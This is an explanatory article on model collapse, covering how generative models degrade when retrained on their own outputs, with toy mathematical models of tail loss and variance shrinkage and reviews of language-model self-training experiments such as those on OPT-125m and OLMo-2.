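# Model collapse and loss of rare cases when models are trained on their own outputs

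## Training a model on its own output: terms and definitions

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models over successive rounds of training on data that earlier models produced. A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new ones, such as text, images or worked solutions to exercises. Its output can return to training by accident, when a developer collects web pages that a chatbot wrote, or on purpose, when human examples run short and the developer has a model write more. Either way, the next model learns partly from the last one's errors and gaps. Some experiments with such training have ended in less varied output, the loss of rare cases or invented content, while others have remained stable. Research groups disagree partly because they use the word "collapse" for different measurements.

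### The loop

Training a model on its own output happens in a loop. A model generates data, and a person, a program or another model selects which data to keep. A developer trains the next model on the selection, with or without other data, and that model generates data for the next pass. Each pass through the loop is a *generation*. *Synthetic data* are data that a model produced, and *real data* come from people or from measurement.

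Selection can be trivial. In the standard version, as *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) sets it out, one starts from real data, fits a model, draws a new dataset from it, fits the next model to that dataset and carries on, keeping everything. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, allow for mixtures as well:

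next dataset = α × (output of the new model) + β × (data of the previous generation) + γ × (original real data)

The three shares add up to 1. With α = 1, each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Researchers disagree about which values describe real training.

Yarin Gal, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Communications of the ACM, in *The Collapse of GPT*, that model collapse needs several steps where "each step depends on the output from the previous step". A hospital that adds synthetic scans to a small set of real ones just once to train a cancer detector is not running such a loop. Passing a text through the same chatbot fifty times doesn't count either. The text may drift, but the model doesn't change, so *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats that drift as a separate phenomenon.

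A model's output can enter its successor's training data as text to imitate or as labels for other data. Suppose an image classifier gives an unlabelled photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, and the developer labels it "cat" and trains the next classifier on it. That label is a *pseudo-label*, a guess that training treats as correct. It omits the first classifier's 10% doubt, and if the animal was a ferret, the next classifier learns an error. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also distinguishes outputs that return as observations from outputs that return as annotations.

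The last way a model can influence the training data is by approving examples. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects generated examples, and a *learned verifier* is a trained model used for this purpose. Even if a learned verifier doesn't write or label any examples, it determines which ones the next model is trained to imitate. An answer key or a calculator used as a verifier adds information from outside the loop, while a learned verifier adds what it learned in its own training, including any errors.

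### Common and rare outcomes

A generative model represents a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. For example, a toy language model might have to complete the sentence "My neighbour keeps a …". In the real text it learned from, the last word was "dog" 70% of the time, "cat" 25%, "parrot" 4% and "ferret" 1%. A perfect model would give the words exactly these probabilities. The *tail* of the distribution consists of the rare outputs, here "ferret" and perhaps "parrot". In practice, the tail may include unusual words, uncommon image classes or problems that a model seldom solves.

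If the perfect model writes 100 sentences as training data for its successor, on average one of them mentions a ferret. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, while the chance that none mentions a dog is practically zero. A rare case can therefore disappear from the training data even when the model is perfect, because a finite sample can easily miss it.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gives every correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4. On real sentences about neighbours, the perfect model has a perplexity of 2.16. If a successor lowers the ferret's probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000 and shares out the difference among the other animals, perplexity on the same text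 rises by less than 4%, to 2.24, but on the ferret sentences alone it rises from 100 to 10,000.

In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use *population risk* for a model's average error over all real data and *tail risk* for its average error over the rare part of that data. Tail risk can rise even when population risk stays steady.

### Origin of the term, and the two stages

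Researchers studied training on machine-written text before the term "model collapse" existed. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) identifies 2021 work by LeBrun and colleagues as the first, and that work found distorted distributions. Most of the later literature, including *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), traces the concept of model collapse to *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues. Also in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues proposed a rival name, Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD ("autophagy" means self-eating), but it did not replace "model collapse". The term reached a wide public when *Nature* published a version of the preprint in July 2024.

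In that version, Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models "mis-perceive reality". In *early model collapse*, the first of two stages, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In *late model collapse*, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much smaller variance. In the toy example, the early stage removes the ferret and then the parrot, and by the end of the late stage every neighbour keeps a dog.

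The definition of late-stage model collapse changed between the 2023 preprint and the 2024 *Nature* paper. In the preprint, the model entangles different *modes* of the data, which are distinct clusters of common outcomes, so that dogs and cats, for example, would blur into one animal. The *Nature* definition drops entanglement and adds reduced variance. These are different kinds of damage, so a test for one may not detect the other.

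The 2024 paper attributes both stages to three errors that compound over the generations. The primary one, according to the paper, is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples, as with the missing ferret. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model's form cannot match the data. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will put probability in the valley between them even with infinite data. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in the optimisation method, and would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly flexible model.

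### Eight definitions

Later authors departed from the 2023 definition, and Shumailov and colleagues sometimes did too. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications on model collapse by hand, recording what the term meant in each, and found eight definitions in three families. Many of the publications had no explicit definition, and several used more than one.

| Family | Definition | A sequence of models has collapsed when … |
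|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1. Catastrophic increase | average error on real data rises fast and severely (papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined) |
| | 2. Any increase | average error is higher than with real data alone, by however little |
| | 3. Divergence | average error grows without limit over the generations |
| Distorted distribution | 4. Collapsing variance | variety shrinks towards zero and outputs towards a single point |
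| | 6. Lost or entangled modes | whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together |
| | 7. Lost tails | rare real data drop out while common cases survive |
| | 8. Hallucinated data | models produce things that the real distribution does not contain |
| Changed scaling with data | 5. Changed scaling law | error no longer falls with more data as it does for real data |

A scaling law is the regular relation between the amount of training data and a model's error. Under definition 5, which comes from *A Tale of Tails*, a model may still improve with every batch of data and count as collapsed, because each batch buys less than it should. (The text of the position paper also counts definition 5 among the distorted distributions, though it concerns the value of extra data and not the shape of the output.)

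The classification comes from participants in the dispute. Schaeffer and Kazdan had both co-written studies arguing that collapse is avoidable, and those studies use definition 3. They concede that readers might find their labels for individual papers inaccurate. But the eight definitions clearly differ, and readers can confirm this without relying on the labels.

The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is titled *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*. It has the same abstract as the 2025 version and the same count of eight definitions. The new title also refers to the paper's second complaint, that many experiments rest on assumptions unlike real training.

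One figure illustrates the trouble well, because two teams read it in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, and then trained successors on a pool to which each generation added synthetic faces. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The FID had doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level, a result the team called collapse.

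Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same curve "more consistent with the conclusion that accumulating data avoids model collapse". They use collapse to mean that performance gets worse with every generation until the models are useless, whereas this curve levels off. Both teams described the curve correctly, since the face generator collapsed by definition 2 but not by definition 3.

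Neither definition determines whether a doubled distance is tolerable. A developer who needs good faces has reason to care about the doubling whether or not the distance plateaus, while someone who fears that the loop will eventually ruin all image generators has reason to care about the plateau. The curve also doesn't show which faces got worse. FID reduces a whole set of images to one number, so it could rise by the same amount if all the faces became blurrier or if one group of people disappeared from the images.

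### Tails, variety, content and overwritten weights

In practice, the kind of damage matters more than the eight definitions, because different tests detect different kinds. Readers of this literature easily confuse four kinds of damage.

"Lost tails" is the narrowest of these terms. It means that rare cases disappear while everything else stays. The loss may harm particular groups of people. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that collapse threatens low-resource communities. Schaeffer and colleagues, who think the general alarm is overblown, also name marginalised groups as likely losers when tails vanish. Counting the outputs in a rare category is not enough to detect the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for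 six rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare group. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. The count stayed high because random disturbances added to the synthetic data pushed other items over the classifier's border into "bag", while also scattering the typical bags away from their centre.

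A model can lose variety in general without losing any category. For example, dogs, cats, parrots and ferrets could all keep their shares of the output while every sentence about a dog became identical. Checking that ferrets still appear would not detect this. A model can also lose a rare category while its measured variety barely changes, because an outcome with a 1% share contributes little to most measures of spread. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest tracking the number of distinct word sequences, which would catch the repeated dog sentence, and separately testing performance on rare entities.

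Wrong content means that the model adds outcomes the real data never contained, which may even raise a measure of variety. In the language-model experiment of the 2024 *Nature* paper, later generations produced text that the original model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that average error in that experiment levelled off, so they would count it as collapse under definition 8 but not under definitions 3, 6 or 7. Wrong content can still be fluent, as when a smooth sentence about a neighbour's pet names an animal that does not exist. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, starts from the premise that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in language models under recursive training.

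*Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. A model stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and an update that improves one skill changes weights on which another depended. This can happen without synthetic data. For example, a model that learns French and then trains on flawless, human-written German may get worse at French. Research on training with generated data also uses "forget" for other effects. The subtitle of the 2023 preprint uses it for what generated data does to models, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates the time to "forget a word", meaning the time until the word stops appearing in the samples, which is tail loss. Shumailov and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting a close concept that cannot fully explain collapse.

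Xie and Hu distinguish catastrophic forgetting, which occurs mainly in classifiers that learn one task after another, from collapse, which occurs mainly in generative models trained on their own output. This distinction is less clear for language models, which are generative but which developers usually update instead of training from scratch. A single round of training on synthetic text can therefore both drop rare cases from the data and overwrite older skills in the weights. When an updated model fails on ferrets, training a new model from scratch on the same synthetic data helps identify the cause. If the new model also fails, ferrets had been lost from the data. If it succeeds, the data were adequate and the update caused the failure.

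## Repeated sampling from a word list and a bell curve

The simplest model that can be trained on its own outputs is a table of word probabilities. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in a collection and dividing by the total. The model then generates data by drawing words at random with those probabilities, and the next model is trained on the words drawn. Counting introduces no errors and there are no weights to overwrite, so if a word disappears over the generations, sampling is the only possible cause.

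### The word list

Suppose that each generation consists of M words drawn from the previous model. A word with probability q is missing from all M draws with probability (1 − q)^M. If q = 1/M, the word turns up once on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it doesn't turn up at all, as with the ferret among 100 sentences. Even a word that turns up three times on average is missing about 5% of the time. The loss is permanent, because a word missing from the sample has a probability of zero in the next model and can never be drawn again.

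The number of different words can therefore fall but never rise, and eventually it must fall to one. As long as two or more words remain, a run of draws may eliminate all but one of them. With M fixed, only finitely many lists of counts are possible, so the chance of such a run always stays above some fixed positive value. Shumailov and colleagues make the argument with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A list with a single word is an absorbing state, meaning the chain can't leave it.

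Which word survives is a lottery weighted by the original shares. If parrots have a 4% share in one generation, they have on average a 4% share in the next sample, so their average share over many runs of the loop never changes. But at the end of any one run, the parrot's share is either 0 or 100%. The average can stay at 4% only if the parrot takes over in 4% of the runs. In the same way, the dog wins 70% of the runs, the cat 25% and the ferret 1%. The chance that a word eventually disappears is thus 1 − q, or 99% for the ferret and 30% for the dog. (The *Nature* paper gives 1 − q as the probability of "losing information", which is easy to mistake for the chance of loss in a single generation.)

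### How long words last

One measure of variety is the chance that two words drawn from the same model differ. In the toy example, it starts at 45%. Two draws from a refitted model pick the same item in its M-word training sample with probability 1/M, in which case they are the same word. Otherwise, they are equivalent to two independent draws from the previous model. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/M. With 100 words per generation, expected variety falls from 45% to 16% after 100 generations and to 0.3% after 500.

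For single words, Suresh and colleagues calculated survival chances in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If a word occurred c times in the original data, the probability that it still exists after t rounds of resampling is at least

1 − exp(−c/t)

The time to lose a word therefore grows roughly in proportion to its original count. A word that occurred 1,000 times has at least an even chance of lasting 1,400 rounds, and one that occurred 10 times has at least an even chance of lasting 14. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words may take a very large number of rounds to disappear. They also compared their bounds with a simulation on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, using models that predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Each generation had a million words. The bounds on the number of surviving words fit the results well, although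 the theory strictly covers only words drawn independently.

A larger dataset protects common words much more than rare ones. A word that occurs once in the original data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whether the data contain a thousand words or a trillion. Adding data makes the words already in the dataset less likely to vanish, but it also brings in new words that occur only once. With a large dataset, the early stage of collapse can therefore start immediately, even if the late stage is thousands of generations away.

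### The bell curve

The second toy model is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has only two numbers to learn, the mean (its centre) and the variance (its spread). Each generation draws n points from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next curve. The usual formula for the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true value on average.

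In almost every run the variance tends to zero, even though each estimate of it is unbiased, because the errors multiply. For example, if a quantity rises or falls by 50% each round with equal chances, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of where it started. Over many rounds nearly all runs shrink, while a few grow large enough to keep the expected value constant.

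In the bell-curve loop, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of exactly 1. (The factor is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1.) The average *logarithm* of this factor is slightly negative, about −1/(n − 1). Logarithms add up where factors multiply, so after t generations the typical variance is about

exp(−t/(n − 1)) × the original variance

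With n = 100, the typical variance is 36% of the original after 100 generations, 0.6% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, falls to 60%, 8% and 0.6% over the same periods.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated a close variant of this loop 10,000 times, with 100 points per generation and the mean fixed at its true value. The variance started at 1 and was at or below 0.05 in about 10% of the runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. Yet the average squared error of the variance was above 12,000 after 500 generations, because the largest variance in any run exceeded 10,000, and a single run with a variance of 10,000 adds about 10,000 to that average.

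The loop therefore meets two definitions of collapse, since its average error diverges and its variety vanishes, but different runs produce the two effects. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run is the better guide for large language models, because a developer sees the outcome of one training sequence and can't average over thousands.

Suresh and colleagues proved that the probability of the standard deviation still exceeding a level ε after t generations is at most (σ₀/ε) × exp(−t/(4n − 1)), where σ₀ is its starting value. Their abstract says the spread disappears in "roughly" n generations. This is best read as meaning that the time is proportional to n, since the typical standard deviation after n generations is still 60% of the original. By this bound, when n = 100, at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. The typical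 run loses that much in about 456. With a million points per generation, 100 generations would reduce the typical variance by only a hundredth of a percent.

### The wandering mean

The mean also changes. Each generation's sample mean differs from the current mean by a random error with variance σ²/n, and the next generation is centred on that sample mean. The mean therefore follows a random walk, and its expected squared distance from the true mean after t generations is tσ²/n, which grows without limit.

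The *Nature* paper's theorem on bell curves combines the two effects. It states that with a fixed sample size the variance tends to zero, while the expected distance between the fitted and the original distribution tends to infinity. The distance is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two bell curves is simple:

(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

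Schaeffer and colleagues point out that only the first term, which measures the difference in means, can diverge. The error grows without limit because the fitted mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. Their formula mistakenly labels the second term, which measures the difference in spreads, as tending to zero. In a typical run it tends to σ², since the fitted standard deviation vanishes and the original one doesn't, and its expected value tends to 2σ². But it stays bounded, so their conclusion holds. With n = 100, after 1,000 generations, the means are expected to contribute 10σ² to the error and the spreads 1.8σ².

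The infinite expected distance is also misleading because the mean eventually settles in any single run, as the steps of the random walk shrink along with the variance. For large n, the mean settles within one original standard deviation of its starting point in more than half of all runs. The expected distance is infinite because of rare runs in which the variance grows enormously and the steps grow with it.

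*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) found that the variance of a point drawn after t generations grows to about σ²(1 + t/n). It grows even though each run of the loop becomes narrower, because it is the variance over all possible runs, and different runs drift to different places. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reproduced both the drifting means and the shrinking spreads in simulations, and both levelled off when the simulations kept all earlier data.

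Even without real data, a loop can keep the expected error finite by generating more points each time. In the preprint's approximation, the expected squared distance is (3/2)σ² times the sum of 1/(sample size) over the generations. That sum stays finite if the sample size grows faster than linearly. Xu and colleagues show that if the sample size doubles every generation, the final expected squared error of the mean is twice the error from the original real sample. But after twenty doublings, the sample must be about a million times its original size.

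### Limited models and imperfect training

The word list involves only the first of the three error sources, finite samples. The same is true of the bell curve if the original data are bell-shaped. If the data have two humps, fitting a single bell curve adds an expressivity error by filling in the valley between them. This error is introduced only in the first generation, because later generations are fitted to data from a bell curve, which a bell curve can match. Shumailov and colleagues call finite sampling the primary error because without it, the process would stop after the first generation.

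Unlike random sampling error, imperfect training can push the estimate in the same direction every generation. Xu and colleagues compare an ordinary sample mean with one that adds a constant error of 1/√n at each step. With n = 100 and the variance held at 1, the random errors partly cancel, and after 100 generations the mean is typically about 1 unit off. The constant errors of 0.1 add up to 10 units over the same period. In the unbiased case, any growth of the sample size faster than linear is enough to prevent collapse as they define it, while in the biased case growth must be faster than quadratic.

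Maximum likelihood, a standard method of fitting distributions, gives a slightly biased estimate of variance because it divides by n instead of n − 1. With n = 100, this removes an extra 1% of the variance per generation, which roughly doubles the speed of the decline. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates worsen collapse for several common distributions, and that removing the bias slows it.

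For large neural networks, nobody can separate the sources of error this neatly, so theorists derive bounds instead of exact rates. Diffusion models, for example, generate data by gradually removing noise. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) give upper and lower bounds on the error these models accumulate when each round combines synthetic data with fresh real data.

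### Biased sampling

So far, each model has generated data with exactly the probabilities it learned. Language models often don't. Developers usually prefer safer, more typical output, and there are several ways to get it:

- A lower *temperature* raises every probability to the power 1/τ, with τ below 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Common words gain and rare ones lose.
- *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most probable words that together reach a share p and discards the rest.
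- *Beam search* tracks a handful of the most probable partial texts and returns the best one it finds.

In the pet example, at a temperature of 0.9 and with so many samples that chance plays no part, one round lowers the ferret's share from 1% to 0.65%. After ten rounds, the dog has 95%, the cat 5% and the ferret about one chance in 200,000. The dog eventually takes over in every run, whereas under faithful sampling another animal would take over in 30% of runs. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the parrot and the ferret in the first round, because the dog and the cat already cover 95%. It then keeps the cat until random drift raises the dog's share to 90%. Beam search would return "dog" every time, so the collapse would finish in one generation.

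Sampling from a bell curve at temperature τ multiplies its variance by τ. This happens in every generation, in addition to the slow decline from finite samples. The table shows how many generations it takes for the typical variance to fall to 1% of the original.

| Points per generation | Faithful sampling | Variance × 0.99 each round | Variance × 0.9 each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 456 | 229 | 40 |
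| 10,000 | 46,000 | 454 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 458 | 44 |

A hundred times more data makes the loop last a hundred times longer if sampling is faithful, but more data soon stops helping if sampling is biased, because the loss no longer comes from having too few samples. The slow rates that Suresh and colleagues report are therefore a poor guide to any loop that uses a low temperature or beam search. Shumailov and colleagues used such a loop for the language-model experiment in their *Nature* paper, generating text with a five-way beam search. The same bias arises when a model solves mathematics problems and mostly returns solutions to the easy ones.

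### A power law cut at rank k

Four pets are too few to show how much is lost when the tail disappears. In real text, word frequencies roughly follow a *power law*, meaning the probability of the i-th most common word is proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. No single rare word matters much, but together rare words make up a considerable share of the text.

Dohmatob and colleagues use a very simple learner in *A Tale of Tails*. It memorises the correct answer for each item in its training data and fails on all other items. Its error is therefore the total probability of the items it has never seen. This leads to a formula in three steps:

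1. The total probability of all items beyond rank K is proportional to K^(−(β−1)), which follows from adding up (or integrating) the power law from K onwards.
2. In T real examples, an item is likely to appear if its probability is at least about 1/T. This covers the ranks up to about T^(1/β). Putting that rank in place of K gives an error proportional to T^(−(β−1)/β), which keeps falling as T grows.
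3. If a generator never produces items beyond rank k, its successor can't learn them from any number of synthetic examples. By the first step, this adds an error proportional to k^(−(β−1)).

Up to constant factors, the result is

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The second term is an error floor. With β = 3/2 and a cut at rank k = 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4% of the real distribution, so the error can't fall below that. Adding synthetic data helps only up to around k^β examples, or roughly 32,000. This is the changed scaling law of definition 5.

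The cutoff arises even if nobody imposes it deliberately, because a generator's T₀ real training examples include only the ranks up to about T₀^(1/β). The error floor is therefore proportional to T₀^(−(β−1)/β), the same order as the generator's own error. With β = 3/2, halving the floor requires eight times as many real examples.

For a chain of n generations with T₀ examples each, Dohmatob and colleagues add up n such terms, so the damage grows in proportion to n. This looks too pessimistic for pure resampling, because the rarest items disappear in the first round and can't be lost again. Applying the survival probabilities of Suresh and colleagues to the same power law gives a lost share that grows roughly as n^((β−1)/β). With β = 3/2, eight times as many generations then double the damage instead of multiplying it by eight.

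A low temperature τ thins the tail without cutting it off. It raises the exponent β to β′ = β/τ, and the error then falls more slowly, as T^(−(β−1)/β′). (The paper's text describes β′ as smaller than β, but its conclusion that learning slows down requires a larger β′.) With β = 3/2, a learner needs 8 times as much data to halve its error on real data. After one round at a temperature of 0.9, it needs 10 times as much, and after ten rounds, about 390 times.

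Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a small simulated language in which each word depends on the one before. They trained the first model on 100,000 examples and sampled with p = 0.95. From the second generation on, each model learned from the best model of the previous generation, so undertrained intermediate models couldn't explain a decline. Performance still dropped quickly with each generation.

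They also trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare among random pairs, and the network learns new divisors in sudden bursts, so each group can be counted as a separate skill. A network trained only on another network's answers stopped improving early and never learned some of the divisors that a network trained on correct answers did.

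## Language models retrained on their own text

Only sampling can remove words from a word list, but language models also learn imperfectly and can overwrite earlier skills. Experiments on them therefore usually measure several kinds of damage at once. The results depend heavily on how researchers generate the text and what they measure afterwards.

### The *Nature* experiment

For their 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on the Wikipedia articles in wikitext2. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data. Fine-tuning on these real articles lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

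The team then had the model write a replacement for its training data. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model continued each block for another 64 tokens using five-way beam search. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the original articles. The team trained the next model on these continuations and continued the process for nine generations after the first model. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

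The experiment had two versions of the loop. In one, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and no original text stayed in the training set. In the other, each model trained for ten epochs, and every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data.

Even the first version used some real text. The models continued blocks taken from the original articles, and the team used real validation text to choose the best model as the base for later generations. Shumailov and colleagues note that this choice means collapse could be more pronounced in practice. They also fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, citing the carbon emissions of large training runs. They expected fine-tuned models to change only moderately, because training keeps them close to their starting point.

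### How far perplexity rose

The *Nature* paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when no original data is kept, and describes the loss as minor when 10% is kept. If the phrase means that perplexity increased by 20 to 28 points, later models reached 54 to 62, which is 59% to 82% above the first model's 34. That roughly fits the paper's graph, whose axis has labels from 35 to 60. The phrase can't mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, because the first model was already above that range.

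Schaeffer and colleagues describe the corresponding graph in the 2023 preprint differently. They say perplexity first rises, then falls and settles at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. If the first model's perplexity is 34, that would be about 38 to 51.

Both descriptions could be correct if the 20 to 28 points were measured at the peak and the percentages at the later plateau. The low end of the percentages may come from the runs that kept 10% of the original data, since the axis labels for those runs stop at 42, which is 24% above 34. Neither paper confirms this reconstruction.

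The loss of performance was substantial, but on either reading the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before any fine-tuning. Even an increase of 28 points would cancel only about a third of the original improvement from 115 to 34.

### More predictable text and new errors

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which had learned from real articles, to calculate the perplexity of every sequence that later models wrote. Over the generations, more sequences had low perplexity, meaning that the first model would have been likely to write them. A long tail of sequences with very high perplexity also appeared.

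Beam search favours typical text, which can explain the first change. The second change can come from accumulated errors. If one model continues a passage about churches with a false statement, the next model learns the statement as if it were correct and may add another error. After several rounds, a sentence that was almost impossible under the first model can be highly probable under the newest.

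This new tail consists of errors, not the rare cases in real text. Those rare cases could disappear while the error tail grows, and the perplexities of generated sequences can't show whether they did.

The paper illustrates the decline with a prompt about English church towers. The first model continued it with a passage on revival architecture, and the fifth generation wrote a long list of languages. By the ninth generation, the continuation was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But the first model's answer was already poor, because it placed a church in the 18th century and then dated it to the late 19th. A single example also can't show how often later models failed in this way.

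Because the generated text contained many repeated phrases, the team tested whether repetition was causing the decline by adding a strong penalty for repeating words. The next models did even worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original. To avoid repeats, the models had chosen less probable continuations, and their successors learned from those. Penalizing repetition is therefore not an easy remedy, but beam search, which the team still used, could still have contributed to the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) again combines OPT-125m, wikitext2 and five-way beam search, though with blocks of 128 tokens.

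### Larger models: OLMo-2

Studies that report collapse often use small models and measure perplexity, while studies that report improvement tend to use stronger models, carefully designed prompts and scores on practical tasks. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors by putting stronger models through a deliberately simple self-training loop. They chose two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, because the developers had published the training data, which let the team measure perplexity on the text the models were originally trained on.

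In each round, a model generated one billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text from nothing or from a random prompt of real text, either 3 or 64 tokens long. After each of three rounds, the team measured perplexity and the average score on six benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as answering factual questions and understanding a passage.

| Model | Prompt | Average score: start, round 1, round 3 | Perplexity: start, round 1, round 3 |
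|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 59.9, 59.5, 58.6 | 11.04, 11.34, 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9, 59.2, 58.4 | 11.04, 11.64, 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9, 59.8, 59.0 | 11.04, 11.50, 12.01 |
| 13B | none | 65.3, 64.5, 63.6 | 9.61, 9.32, 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3, 64.6, 63.1 | 9.61, 9.64, 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3, 64.0, 63.6 | 9.61, 9.63, 10.12 |

Every version ended with a lower average score and higher perplexity than it started with. For the 7B model, 64-token prompts preserved the most benchmark performance but led to the highest perplexity. Benchmark losses differed by task. Without a prompt, the 7B model lost 3 points on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, but only 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

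The 13B model without a prompt is an exception in the first round, because its perplexity improved from 9.61 to 9.32 even as its average score fell. The improvement may be an accident of measurement. For their control experiments, Nakamura and colleagues list the same benchmark scores for this model before and after the round, but a slight rise in perplexity, from 10.50 to 10.60.

### Possible causes of the OLMo-2 decline

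Filtering the generated text by perplexity helped little in one experiment, which suggests that the problem is not just a minority of badly written texts. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model generate three billion tokens, sorted the texts by the model's own perplexity and trained on only the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without filtering and 59.9 at the start. Choosing the middle third may have prevented a small loss, but no third improved on the original model. All three filtered versions also had slightly higher perplexity on real text than the unfiltered one.

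The team then checked for a loss of variety by converting each generated text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the texts were on average. This diversity score had no consistent relationship with benchmark performance, so the team concluded that a lack of diversity was unlikely to be the main cause. That conclusion doesn't extend to rare cases, because they barely affect the average.

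There was more evidence that poor text quality explained the losses. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judged whether generated or real texts would be better training material. When the 7B model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the real text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. But its ratings didn't predict the losses well. In the first round, the 13B model's best-rated texts came from 64-token prompts, and training on them led to the largest drop in average score.

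To check that the training procedure itself wasn't at fault, the team trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from Dolmino, the collection that the OLMo-2 developers had used for a later stage of training. The 7B model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. Perplexity improved for both. This makes it unlikely that the settings alone caused the decline, although Dolmino differs from the original training data in more than being real. With a billion tokens from the original collection, the 13B model's average slipped to 65.1, still above the 64.5 it reached with its own text. (The corresponding row for the 7B model looks like a transcription error, since its scores resemble those of the 13B model.)

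### Small losses over three rounds

The OLMo-2 losses are small, and the paper gives one result per setting without error bars, but the losses are probably not just noise. Average scores fell in all three rounds for both models and all three kinds of prompt, making 18 decreases in total. The six first-round changes aren't independent because they share starting scores. But if later scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the other 12 changes would all be decreases only about once in 4,000 cases.

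Scores on individual benchmarks are less reliable. Training the 13B model on real Dolmino text lowered its MMLU score from 63.4 to 59.1, a larger drop than self-generated text caused on any benchmark. A fall of one or two points on a single test is therefore weak evidence about the effects of synthetic data.

Three rounds are also too few to show whether the decline would continue steadily or soon level off. In the 7B model without a prompt, perplexity rose by 0.30, then 0.31, then 0.18, which is compatible with either. The models collapsed if any increase in average error counts as collapse, but the experiment doesn't show whether the error would grow without limit. It also doesn't show whether the models lost rare cases, since neither the benchmarks nor average perplexity measured those separately.

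Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse in naive self-training is "inherent to the training procedure itself", but one later experiment suggests that this is too broad. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on text it had generated without a prompt. The model improved on several tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, even though no one had filtered the text for quality.

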